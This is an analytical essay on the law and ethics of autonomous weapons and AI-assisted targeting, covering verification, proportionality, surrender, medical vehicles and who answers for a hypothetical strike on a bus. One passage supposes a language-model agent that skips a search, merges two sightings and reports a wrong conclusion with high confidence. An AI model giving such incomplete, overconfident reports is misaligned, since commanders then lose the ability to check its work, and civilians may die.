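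Limiting where and for how long a weapon operates can greatly reduce its mistakes without any improvement in the software. Consider a hypothetical weapon that mistakes one civilian vehicle in ten for a tank. Over 24 hours on a village road with 500 civilian vehicles, it would make about 50 such mistakes. Over 20 minutes in a valley where two civilian vehicles pass each day, the chance of a mistake would be roughly 1 in 360.

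Sari objects that the ICRC has misunderstood the duty to verify. He divides it into four tasks:

1. Gather information about the possible target.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
3. Decide whether the law classes such a thing as a military objective.
4. Confirm that the particular thing about to be struck is the thing those judgements concern.

The fourth task cannot be finished in advance, because Article 57 concerns the actual objectives of the attack, which nobody knows at activation. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is one. Sari finds support in the war crimes case against the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević. The appeal judges refused to accept that the general character of the area made attacks lawful, and looked at who was targeted in each incident.

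Two Israeli weapons show how the tasks can move from people to machines. The Harpy, an attack drone, circles over an area until it detects a radar signal, compares the signal with a library of hostile radars, and dives at the radar if they match. People have already decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, and emitting such a signal is very nearly what makes an object a target. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

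The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that uses a camera and learned images of its target type. A pilot normally assigns each bomb a target, but Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches for both artillery and air-defence vehicles, ranks what it finds and chooses among them. The weapon would have to infer what an object is from features such as its shape, so it would do much more of the verifying.

Sari argues that the ICRC must either conclude that no autonomous weapon is lawful, which it does not claim, or accept that machines can perform part of the legal assessment. The first conclusion follows if only people may make legal assessments, because one of those assessments has to wait until the machine finds something. Sari himself accepts the second option, arguing that Article 57 imposes duties on those who plan or decide on attacks but does not specify which tools they may use to fulfil them.

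The ICRC's partial answer is that a commander who knows that only enemy tanks can be in the valley has already judged every vehicle there, so the weapon's matching adds no new legal conclusion. But this works only if the commander's knowledge is good. If a farmer's lorry might drive in, software has to tell it from a tank at the last moment. The two positions lead to much the same result in a valley with no civilians but differ on a village road, where Sari would allow an attack if the software was good enough and the ICRC would forbid it.

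Under his proviso, if a person could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the law requires the person to do it, other things being equal. He would let a machine do all the verifying only if it could meet the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC makes the compatible point that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse skipping a precaution that another available weapon would allow. A platoon leader with a working remote-controlled drone could use it to wait until the truck left the clinic, and might be legally obliged to do so. Jamming matters legally as well as tactically because it changes what is feasible.

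Proportionality is harder still. Sari thinks nobody can assess it until the weapon has chosen a target, and he sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon could send its pictures to a person, which takes time and a working link. It could assess proportionality itself, which he considers beyond current AI. Or it could break off the attack whenever civilians or their property might be at risk.

Breaking off the attack is the most promising option for the truck, since it replaces a question about values with one about classification, such as whether anything civilian is within, say, 200 metres. A mistake would usually let a target escape instead of killing a patient. But the weapon still has to recognise a clinic, and an enemy who discovered the rule could park every truck beside one. Sari also points out that almost any attack might damage some civilian property, so a strict version of the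 rule would make the weapon nearly useless.

The US view resembles Sari's. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual states that the law places duties on people, not weapons, so a weapon need not make legal determinations. The commander must judge whether using it in the circumstances is lawful. Directive 3000.09 adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" allows for the difference between a ship defending itself against missiles and a drone over a village, but it gives an operator very little to measure a decision against.

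Human Rights Watch wants a treaty to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people. Meaningful human control requires people to understand and influence a weapon enough to be responsible for its effects. Human Rights Watch also relies on human rights law, so its concerns extend to police use. For a weapon used in an empty valley, it might reach the same conclusion as the ICRC, depending on how it interprets "meaningful". Both organisations want fixed international limits that a commander cannot set aside, while the US government prefers to leave more to the commander's judgement.

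### When a person only approves

Villar argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that decision-support software can undermine human judgement as badly as fully autonomous weapons can, even though a person approves each target. The title refers to the AI company Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to let its models run fully autonomous weapons.

Villar distinguishes control from judgement. An operator who can approve or stop an attack has control, but judgement also requires knowing enough about the situation to decide whether the attack is lawful. Operators must interpret drone footage and intercepted calls themselves when software only displays them, but software that turns the same material into a recommended target has already selected which facts matter, possibly by criteria unrelated to the law. Villar therefore argues that approving the recommendation is not a legal assessment.

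A person can still refuse a recommendation, a real safeguard that an autonomous weapon beyond recall lacks. An operator who sees stretchers beside the truck can reject the software's label, whatever the score. Villar goes too far if she means that no recommendation can leave room for judgement, because an operator with time and access to the original footage can examine it independently of the software.

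An operator needs a reason to refuse a recommendation, and often has to find it in material the software has selected. In a drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, people who were free to ignore a robot still reversed most of their identifications when it disagreed. An army could test its own operators by inserting known errors into the recommendations during training, such as a marked ambulance listed as a target. If operators approved most of these errors, their power to refuse would provide very little protection against the software's mistakes.

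If the definition of autonomous weapons covers only machines that perform every step without a person, an army could keep a system outside the rules on such weapons by adding an operator who approves everything. Sari thinks this concern is valid and wants "selection" defined broadly enough to prevent it. The rules on attack apply whether or not the system counts as autonomous, so the operator's approval doesn't make an unlawful strike lawful.

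In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026) worries about software that acts before anyone has a recommendation to approve. She discusses agents built on large language models, which can take an instruction in plain language, divide it into smaller tasks, direct sensors, assess the results and try again. A commander might ask such an agent to work out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The agent could decide which cameras to use, whether two conflicting speed readings belong to the same truck, and when it has enough evidence to stop looking.

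Each of those decisions requires judgement that an analyst would once have exercised. In the clinic case, suppose the platoon leader asks an agent to find whatever is supplying the enemy guns. The agent follows one road, treats two sightings as one truck and reports its conclusion with high confidence. It never sends the drone to the back of the clinic, where an ambulance crew is unloading that truck. The leader can refuse to attack, but has no reason to ask what the drone would have seen there.

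Davidovic concludes that armies cannot justifiably use some of these agents to combine intelligence or manage battles where lives are at stake, at least under current and foreseeable conditions. She admits that it is unclear how far armies have got with them. But in its AI strategy of January 2026, the US Department of Defense called for agents in everything from planning campaigns to executing attacks. Its innovation unit then offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct many vehicles in plain language.

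Commanders have always relied on staff to filter information, and some of those staff are careless. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer why nobody looked behind the clinic, and an officer who helps plan the attack shares the legal duty to verify the target. Replacing the officer with an agent removes one of the people who owe that duty. If the agent recorded where it had looked and which reports it had discarded, the commander could at least check for gaps when there was time to read the record.

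### Dignity, moral reasoning and Arkin's reply

Unlike all these legal arguments, the dignity objection would not weaken if machines became very accurate. The objection is that a person's death should follow from another person's decision, and that a machine that kills on the basis of sensor readings treats its victim as an object to process. It applies to the killing of enemy soldiers as well as civilians. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, helped to bring it into the debate in a 2013 report.

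The same objection seems to apply to ordinary weapons. An artillery crew that shells a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it. A defender of the objection can answer that the crew at least decided to attack those people at that place and time. But a commander who activates an autonomous weapon also decides to attack a kind of target in a particular place, so the two cases differ only in degree.

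If soldiers attacking a town would wrongly kill ten civilians and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill five, anyone who treats dignity as an absolute bar to using autonomous weapons must accept five more deaths. Many of the townspeople would presumably prefer the machines. If dignity is one consideration among several, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh it.

The objection based on dignity seems strongest where software selects individuals from data about them, such as their movements or telephone contacts, and weakest where a weapon attacks an unoccupied radar. It therefore doesn't match the legal categories very well. A list of names that an officer approves in 20 seconds each may offend dignity more than an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks, although attacks on tanks also kill their crews.

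Another objection is that killing requires moral reasoning, which machines cannot do. Strawser, whose principle of unnecessary risk supports remote-controlled drones, developed this argument with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins in 2015. They argued that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and that even a machine that always behaved correctly would not be acting for the right reasons. They compared such a machine to a racist who joins an army to kill people he hates but obeys every rule. Most people would rather send a different soldier, even if both would fire at the same targets.

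The comparison is effective, but part of the discomfort probably comes from doubt about what the racist will do in situations the rules do not cover. A machine has no hatred to act on, so the remaining worry is how it will behave in situations its designers did not foresee, which is a practical question as much as a moral one. Anyone who still objects to a machine that handles those situations well must hold the hard-to-defend view that a soldier's reasons matter more than the victims' chances of survival.

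In work published from 2009, Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire until the target is confirmed. It feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge. It also would not ignore evidence because it expected an attack, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each intended use of force against rules drawn from the law and block any that broke them.

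Arkin does not claim that existing weapons meet this standard, and he has supported a moratorium until they do. He is right that soldiers commit crimes out of rage and kill people by mistake out of fear, so it is unfair to compare an imperfect machine with an ideal soldier.

But a lack of fear or anger does not help a machine to recognise a farmer, and the governor can only apply the law to the facts it receives. If the software misidentifies the farmer's lorry as a military truck, the governor will let the attack go ahead. The machine also has no compassion, and would not object to a criminal order unless somebody had programmed it to. A fault in one program could make a thousand weapons misidentify the same kind of lorry on the same day, whereas a frightened soldier endangers only the people nearby.

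A distant operator already has much of the calm that Arkin wants from a robot. Armies could also require both a person and Arkin's governor program to approve each attack. That would prevent some crimes and errors without letting a machine start an attack on its own. It would not help when the link to the operator fails or when missiles arrive faster than anybody can react, so Arkin's case for full autonomy is strongest in those cases.

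### When an enemy may attack a supply robot

The rules for attacking a supply vehicle are the same whether or not software drives it. A UGV carrying ammunition to soldiers is plainly a military objective, and so is one carrying their food and water, because supplying troops contributes to military action. A commercial vehicle becomes a target when the army uses it for such work and may stop being one when the army returns it to its owner. If nobody is aboard, the attacker mostly has to consider people and property nearby.

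A vehicle's legal position changes when it carries a wounded soldier. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on a soldier who is too badly wounded to fight and attempts no hostile act. Articles 8 and 21 also protect the vehicle itself if an army assigns it exclusively to medical work and keeps it under its control. The assignment can be temporary, and the definition of a medical transport does not require a driver or a medic on board. The First Geneva Convention, which binds every state, also protects vehicles that carry the wounded.

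A UGV that delivers shells in the morning could therefore qualify as an ambulance on the way back, if the army devotes the whole return journey to the casualty. It loses that status if it also carries working weapons to another position or uses a mounted gun to attack. The casualty still counts as out of combat, but the enemy may then have a lawful reason to attack the vehicle. Lawyers disagree about whether the attacker must count a wounded soldier when assessing proportionality, since Article 51 mentions only civilians. The ICRC has argued that attackers must, while the Pentagon has taken the opposite view in its manual. No court appears to have decided a case about an uncrewed ambulance.

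The enemy also has to be able to tell that the UGV is protected. A red cross makes the protection visible but does not create it, and the army must cover or remove the cross before loading ammunition. If the UGV is unmarked, much depends on what the attacker could see. The drone crew that hit the evacuation UGV near Pokrovsk in March 2026 may have broken the law, depending on whether the casualty was already aboard and whether their camera showed a person lying on the platform.

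An autonomous weapon would make this problem worse. The same model of supply UGV takes ammunition forward and brings the wounded back, so its legal status can change after the weapon's launch. Supply UGVs otherwise look like ideal targets for such a weapon, since they are military equipment and usually carry nobody, but a target profile based on their shape would match on both journeys. The ICRC's test, that a target's legal status should stay stable between activation and strike, would rule out such a profile wherever the enemy uses these vehicles for evacuation.

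### Surrendering to a machine

Soldiers can surrender to a machine if a person is watching through it. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island signalled their surrender to an unarmed American reconnaissance drone. Article 41 protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, if the enemy recognises that intention or should recognise it in the circumstances. An operator who sees raised hands must hold fire, even if no friendly soldier is close enough to take a prisoner.

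An autonomous weapon must itself recognise when an enemy is surrendering, but there is no single agreed signal. The ICRC notes that Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to raise it. Wounded soldiers may be unconscious, or may wave their arms in pain. An army could program its weapons to respect one signal, such as a radio code, but it could not lawfully ignore the surrender of an enemy who had never heard of the code and put up his hands instead.

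In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) repeated its warning that autonomous weapons which target people could break the ban on denying quarter, which prohibits fighting so as to leave no survivors. The risk is greatest when an army uses them in large numbers, because later machines may strike people whom the first has already wounded. Allowing the weapons to target only vehicles reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a weapon that recognises only a tank will still attack it when the crew have climbed out and are standing beside it with their hands up.

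A soldier might try to surrender to a supply UGV, perhaps because it is the only enemy presence on the road. If the operator sees this on the video, the army must stop its gunners and drone crews from attacking that soldier. If the UGV is driving itself and the dispatcher is watching another screen, the soldier may have met the legal requirements for surrender without anybody noticing. Whether the army "should" have recognised the surrender would then depend partly on how many vehicles it had assigned one person to watch.

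## Who answers when an attack goes wrong

In a hypothetical case, a bus is taking 22 villagers home along a road behind the front. The scout drone's software labels it "troop carrier, 91%". The attack drone's operator looks at the picture for nine seconds and approves a strike that kills 14 passengers. Investigators then establish what four parties knew before the strike.

| Party | What they knew | What they did not know |
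|---|---|---|
| Operator | All 60 labels checked that week had seemed right | How often the software mistook buses for troop carriers |
| Battalion commander, who ordered the unit to use the software | It had mislabelled two buses in the past month, and operators had caught both errors | The developer's test results |
| Developer | The software had labelled 6 of 40 test buses as troop carriers | Which roads the army would use it on |
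| State | Its defence ministry had the test report, with the result for buses in an annex | That no front-line unit had received the annex |

All four contributed to the deaths, but it is quite possible that no individual committed a war crime.

### The operator

The Rome Statute is the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals. Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the statute sets another standard for the particular crime. The person must mean to cause a consequence, such as a death, or be "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". They must also be aware of any circumstance that is part of the crime, such as the passengers being civilians.

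The obvious charge against the operator would be intentionally directing an attack against civilians. In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Coco (2023) analyses a nearly identical case, in which a drone misidentifies a civilian car as a military vehicle and its operator authorises the attack. He concludes that the operator's mistake would probably rule out knowledge that the victims were civilians, and therefore intent to attack civilians.

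Article 32 of the statute makes such a mistake of fact a defence, even if the mistake is unreasonable. An operator who honestly but foolishly trusted the label would have a defence, although judges might take a very foolish belief as a sign that the operator was lying. If a recording caught the operator saying "that looks like a bus" before approving the attack, the defence would probably fail.

Coco considers two ways around the problem. The first, proposed by one scholar, is to interpret "knowledge" to include wilful blindness, where a person suspects the truth and avoids confirming it. No ICC judgment had adopted this interpretation by 2023, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that the operator intended to attack civilians. The second is to charge the operator with causing excessive civilian harm. But that crime requires the attacker to have judged the harm excessive, and an operator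 who thought the bus was full of soldiers never weighed any civilian harm.

The law is even less certain if the operator is on the loop and fails to stop the weapon. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a weapon programmed to attack tanks that hits a bus full of civilians while its operator does nothing. Additional Protocol I requires states to punish grave breaches that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to do so. But the Rome Statute's drafters deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars disagree about what follows from that. Failing to verify a target or suspend an attack breaks the rules on precautions, but neither treaty makes this a crime in itself. A court would also have to ask whether the operator could have stopped the weapon in time.

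### Honest mistakes without a machine

A soldier who looked at the bus through binoculars and honestly mistook it for a troop carrier would have the same defence. In 2015 an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but denied that anyone had committed a war crime, saying it had not intentionally attacked a hospital.

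The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that autonomous weapons create a new problem only if they widen the existing accountability gap. He expects the gap to shrink because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the accountability gap exists but does not accept that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors, because there are few statistics on human mistakes in targeting and the two kinds of error are often linked. In the bus case, the software mislabels the vehicle, but people chose the training pictures, set the threshold and gave the operator nine seconds.

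Heller is right that the operator's legal position hardly changes when software is involved. But the comparison with soldiers leaves out the software's error rate, which could make accountability easier. The developer had measured it before the strike, so somebody could have acted on it, whereas armies seldom know how often a particular soldier mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.

According to Bo, as of May 2025 no one had been prosecuted for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting. Predictions about how a court would treat the bus case therefore rely on older cases.

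### The commander

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective command and control, if the crimes result from a failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if the commander knew, or in the circumstances "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them or to report them for investigation and prosecution.

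"Should have known" is a much easier standard for a prosecutor to meet than Article 30's, and the two earlier mistakes with buses gave the battalion commander good reason to look into the software. But Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the operator made an honest mistake, there is no crime for the commander to answer for. Coco doubts that command responsibility would work in such a case.

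Some scholars would treat the weapon as the subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that "crime" in this context could simply mean a forbidden act, even if whatever carried it out was incapable of guilt. Coco calls this a minority view without support in practice or case law.

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues that there is no real accountability gap. She would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the system, authorised a use that was lawful and consistent with the system's purpose, and met the duties of command when something went wrong. If the commander failed any of these tests "and a war crime ensues", she considers the commander liable. Requiring a war crime is the difficulty, because a careless commander and an honest operator can kill 14 people without committing one.

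The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that command responsibility fails when applied to autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later recommends it as a key mechanism against commanders who deploy weapons with foreseeable defects. The recommendation would make sense as a proposal to change the law, but it goes beyond the current Article 28.

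West's account is more useful as a guide to what commanders should find out beforehand. She lists five things:

1. How many people or objects of doubtful status are in the area.
2. How well the system tells civilian from military ones.
3. How old its data are, and how it weighs old against new.
4. How far it leans towards not attacking when the case is ambiguous.
5. Whether it can leave certain targets alone even when attacking them would be lawful.

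The battalion commander had part of the answer to the second question and apparently never asked for the rest.

National military law can fill some of the gap. American law, for instance, can punish neglect of duty without proof that anyone intended harm. If the commander had a duty to report the two earlier errors and did not, a military court or a superior could punish that failure. The penalty would probably be much lighter than for a war crime, but it would be for what the commander did wrong.

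### The developer

The developer knew the most about the software's errors. But Article 30 applies to developers too, and knowing that software sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers is very different from knowing that it will do so on a particular road. The case against an engineer who deliberately programmed the software to target buses would be much stronger.

Causation is also difficult to establish, because the engineer may have finished work years before the war and several people made decisions between the last test and the strike. Bo expects courts to ask what the developer could have foreseen, but warns that this may be impossible to answer when nobody can explain how a network reached its output. In the bus case, however, a court would not need that explanation, because the test report had already recorded the error.

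What the developer disclosed probably matters more. The developer made the figure easy to overlook by putting it in an annex, but the ministry could still have found it. If the developer had left the figure out, the ministry might be able to sue, and in some countries a prosecutor might consider fraud charges. The victims' families would find it harder to sue successfully. Since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, American military contractors have had a defence against many product-liability claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that the government did not know about.

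### The state

A state can be responsible even when no individual is found guilty. According to SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, state responsibility requires a breach of an international obligation that is attributable to the state. Fault matters only if the obligation itself requires it. State responsibility covers every binding rule of humanitarian law, including those that apply while a weapon is still in development, whereas individuals answer only for serious breaches that amount to war crimes.

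Attribution is easy in the bus case. West explains that a state is responsible for whatever its armed forces do in an armed conflict, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The Lieber Institute suggests that attribution becomes difficult if a weapon acts unpredictably without specific human direction. West's view is more convincing because the armed forces decided to use the weapon, and that decision is attributable to the state whatever the weapon does next.

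A breach is harder to establish. Many military lawyers think that an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target does not violate the rule of distinction. The villagers' best argument would be that the state did not take every feasible precaution. Its ministry had a test report showing that the software mislabelled 15% of buses, but did not warn the operators. A second pass by the scout drone might also have shown the passengers.

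State responsibility is well suited to cases where knowledge is divided among several people. The developer knew the error rate, the commander knew of earlier mistakes, and the operator knew how little time there was. No one person knew all of this, but the state had most of the information through its ministry and its officers. SIPRI describes state responsibility as collective because many of a state's agents carry out its duties at different stages.

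A state that broke the law must stop the violation, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation. But the claim normally belongs to another state, which may not pursue it. If the villagers sue for themselves, foreign courts will often dismiss the case because states have immunity. If a case goes ahead, the evidence about the software may be secret. Governments can also pay without accepting responsibility, as the United States did after the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

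### Whether recklessness would close the gap

Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, states that when an algorithm, or a person relying on one, causes the harm, no human has the mental state that the crime requires. One remedy for this legal gap would be to change the required mental state.

A reckless person foresees that harm may result, accepts the risk and goes ahead. ICC judges have generally read Article 30 of the Rome Statute as excluding recklessness. In a 2009 decision in the Bemba case, they required knowledge close to certainty. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the court's Katanga judgment confirmed this strict reading. By contrast, the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness as enough for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, as did the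 UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The same conduct could therefore be criminal before one court but not another.

If each approved strike has a 2% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, the operator can be fairly confident that any single strike will not hit one. Over 200 independent strikes, however, the chance of hitting at least one is about 98%, so the battalion commander could be nearly certain that the software would contribute to civilian deaths at some point. That knowledge probably would not satisfy Article 30, because a prosecutor must prove the required mental state for a particular attack. Commanders of ordinary artillery also know that some shells will go astray in a long campaign.

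*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (Bo, 2021) examines what mental state should be required when people attack with semi-autonomous weapons or with AI support. Recklessness seems to fit someone who knowingly accepts a risk of killing civilians. But according to a summary of Bo's findings by the Asser Institute, the Dutch research centre where she works, even a lower standard would not be met in most cases where people work with such machines. Autonomy changes what the people involved can perceive and understand, including the risk.

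In the bus case, the operator trusted the label after a week of good results, so probably did not think of the risk at all. The commander, however, knew that the software had mislabelled two buses and kept using it without issuing a warning or adding a check. The commander could reply that operators had caught both errors, which suggested that the safeguard worked. A court might accept this, but the commander would still have a serious case to answer. A recklessness standard would therefore close part of the gap, mainly for people above the operator.

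It would also give commanders a reason to avoid learning about errors, since a commander who never read the reports would not have accepted a known risk. A negligence standard would deal with this by covering risks that people should have noticed. For negligence, the US Model Penal Code requires a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take. Coco suggests that lawmakers consider negligence, or even liability regardless of mental state, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. He also mentions legal scholar Jens Ohlin's proposal for a separate offence of recklessly perpetrating an international crime.

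Negligence would be a reasonable standard for a ministry official who had months to read an annex, but it is harsh for an operator who has nine seconds to decide. Fear of prosecution might also make operators hold fire when the vehicle really is bringing troops to attack the platoon. Early studies found that people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias, but Coco notes that this finding is disputed.

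### The responsibility gap

Philosophers were discussing the problem before most lawyers took it up. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, in an article about machines that learn. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine acts on rules that it has developed from experience and that no person wrote.
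3. Its maker and its operator therefore cannot, in principle, predict everything it will do.
4. So neither can fairly be held responsible for what they could not predict.
5. The machine cannot take their place, so in some cases nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that societies must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow applied a related argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered.

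1. A war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if the weapon made a choice they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the order did not determine which target the weapon chose.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
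5. Since nobody can be held responsible, using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but understand too little to be held fully responsible.

Governments at the Geneva talks widely agree with both philosophers about the machine's responsibility, according to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, so the dispute is about the responsibility of the people involved. Matthias's argument is weakest where he infers that people can't control a machine because they can't predict what it will do. Nobody could have predicted that the software would mislabel this bus on this road, but the developer could predict that it would mislabel about one bus in seven. People can often control a risk without knowing when the harm will occur, for example by keeping a weapon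 away from roads that buses use.

Sparrow's first premise is also too strong if it requires someone to be at fault for every death. West points out that any weapon can have an unforeseeable hardware failure and kill civilians through nobody's fault. Such deaths are tragic, but people don't usually conclude from them that the whole war is unjust. A more modest premise would be that an army may not use a weapon in a way that makes it routinely impossible to find those at fault.

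### Accepting, sharing and assigning responsibility

The most natural reply to Sparrow is that a commander who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for the result. A man who releases a dog he knows bites strangers cannot excuse himself by saying he did not know whom it would bite. Similarly, a commander who deploys software known to mistake buses for troop carriers answers for that choice. Sparrow anticipated this reply and accepted that armies might treat autonomous weapons like artillery that sometimes misses, but he thought this would become less fair as the weapons made more of their own choices.

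The reply works well for the known weakness with buses. It would work less well if the software had passed a careful test with hundreds of buses and failed only because of an unusual pattern of shadows. The commander would then have accepted a general risk of error but had no warning of this particular one. According to West, no individual is criminally liable for unforeseeable software failures of this kind, though the state may still be held responsible.

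Several people can also be responsible for different contributions. The operator looked too briefly, the commander ignored a pattern, and the ministry kept useful information from its soldiers. This account is more accurate than blaming one person for all 14 deaths, but if each contribution falls short of an offence, nobody is punished. Sharing responsibility also makes excuses easier. Hathaway and Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe how the people who prepare a strike can blame the commander, while the commander blames the intelligence.

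Armies can reduce this problem by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. In 2015, the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon did. They called this a "blank check". It would guarantee that someone faced the consequences, but agreeing to take the blame does not make a person guilty, and a criminal court should not imprison a general for that agreement alone.

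Assigning duties is more promising. For example, an army could require one named officer to record every vehicle the software mislabels, compare the errors each week and suspend the software if they reach a limit. An officer who ignored two mislabelled buses would then be personally responsible for that failure.

The families can receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. Many legal systems separate compensation from blame, for instance by making employers pay for accidents that involved no crime. The families may also want an apology, an explanation or a trial, and money does not replace those. But they should not have to wait for a conviction before someone pays for a funeral or a wheelchair.

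### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, neither of which depends on whether a person presses a button.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The "system" includes operators and procedures as well as software. One can test this by changing a morally important fact and asking whether the outcome would change.

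The people who deployed the software wanted to stop enemy troops and spare civilians. Suppose children had been waving from the windows. The software classified the vehicle mainly by its size and shape, so the label would probably have been the same. The operator might have noticed the children, but someone who glances at a screen for nine seconds and expects the label to be right could easily miss them. If the attack would have gone ahead either way, the system failed the tracking condition.

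The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, its capabilities and possible effects. That person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

It is less clear whether the tracing condition is met. The operator understood the moral seriousness of the approval but not the error rate. The developer understood the error rate but not the road. The battalion commander knew about the road and the earlier errors, and could have asked for the test report. If being in a position to find out is enough, the commander meets the condition. If the ministry had refused to release the report, perhaps nobody in the battalion would have met it, although an official in the ministry might have.

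The bus case can therefore meet the tracing condition but not the tracking condition. Naming the commander as responsible would not make the system respond to civilians, and better cameras could improve tracking without making anyone more answerable. The account explains well why a hurried approval is not control, but it gives no numerical threshold. People may also disagree about which reasons the system should follow, since a commander worried about reinforcements and a villager on the bus would weigh them differently.

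### Blame for the nearest person

The operator's approval is the easiest step to find in the log, so the operator may take most of the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She found that control in aviation had moved increasingly to automated systems, while responsibility for accidents stayed with the pilot.

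Something similar happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had a duty to watch the road, but the company had chosen the software and given one person the tedious job of supervising it.

Bo uses the idea of a "forced error", a human mistake that earlier decisions in the system made inevitable. If the army gave its operator nine seconds to decide, no error rate and no second camera, the approval comes close to a forced error. It would be unfair to punish the operator as if the choice had been free and informed. The excuse is much weaker if the operator had two minutes and a clear view but wasn't paying attention.

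A fair inquiry should ask what the operator could have done differently. Investigators could show other trained operators the same picture under the same time limit, without telling them what happened. If 18 out of 20 approve the attack, the fault probably lies with the procedure, but if only two approve it, the operator has more to explain. The test would be imperfect because the participants would not be tired or afraid, but it would be better than judging the operator with knowledge of the outcome.

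### Logs, investigations and named officers

An investigator first needs to know what was on the operator's screen. A useful log would keep the picture, the label, the score, the software version, the time available and any other evidence the operator opened. It should also record decisions made long before the strike, including who set the threshold. Marijan wants this documentation to cover the whole life of a system, in a form that independent reviewers can use.

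A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence score of 0.94. The legal adviser has 30 seconds. The commander has no procedure for the situation and has to invent one.

The article suggests several procedures for units to try. The operator would read out the recommendation, the score, the software model and where its data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each before authorising the strike. A flag would warn when the software had been updated recently or its training data were doubtful. Riskier strikes would need a second approver, and each strike that used AI would be reviewed afterwards under a named authority.

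Reading out "91%" would not have saved the bus, and a second approver looking at the same picture might have made the same mistake. The article's most useful suggestion is that the legal adviser ask whether the unit can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI. In the bus case, the answer would have been no. Asking takes a few seconds, but finding the missing evidence could take much longer.

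West also discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Margulies called "dynamic diligence". Units would monitor a system continuously, test it regularly, adapt it to changing conditions and be able to override it or shut it down. Under this scheme, the first mislabelled bus should have prompted a software check well before the fatal strike. None of these procedures appears to have been tested in a real targeting cell, so their effect on errors is unknown.

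Investigations are also part of a state's legal duties. An ICRC (2023) blog post notes that states must prevent and suppress violations of humanitarian law, and that discussions of autonomous weapons have dealt with this only superficially. The duty to investigate should not depend on early signs of a crime, because only an investigation can show whether the operator made an honest mistake. Investigators should also be able to recommend changes to the procedure and the software, since punishing one operator would leave the same error in every other unit's copy.

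### Paying without proving a crime

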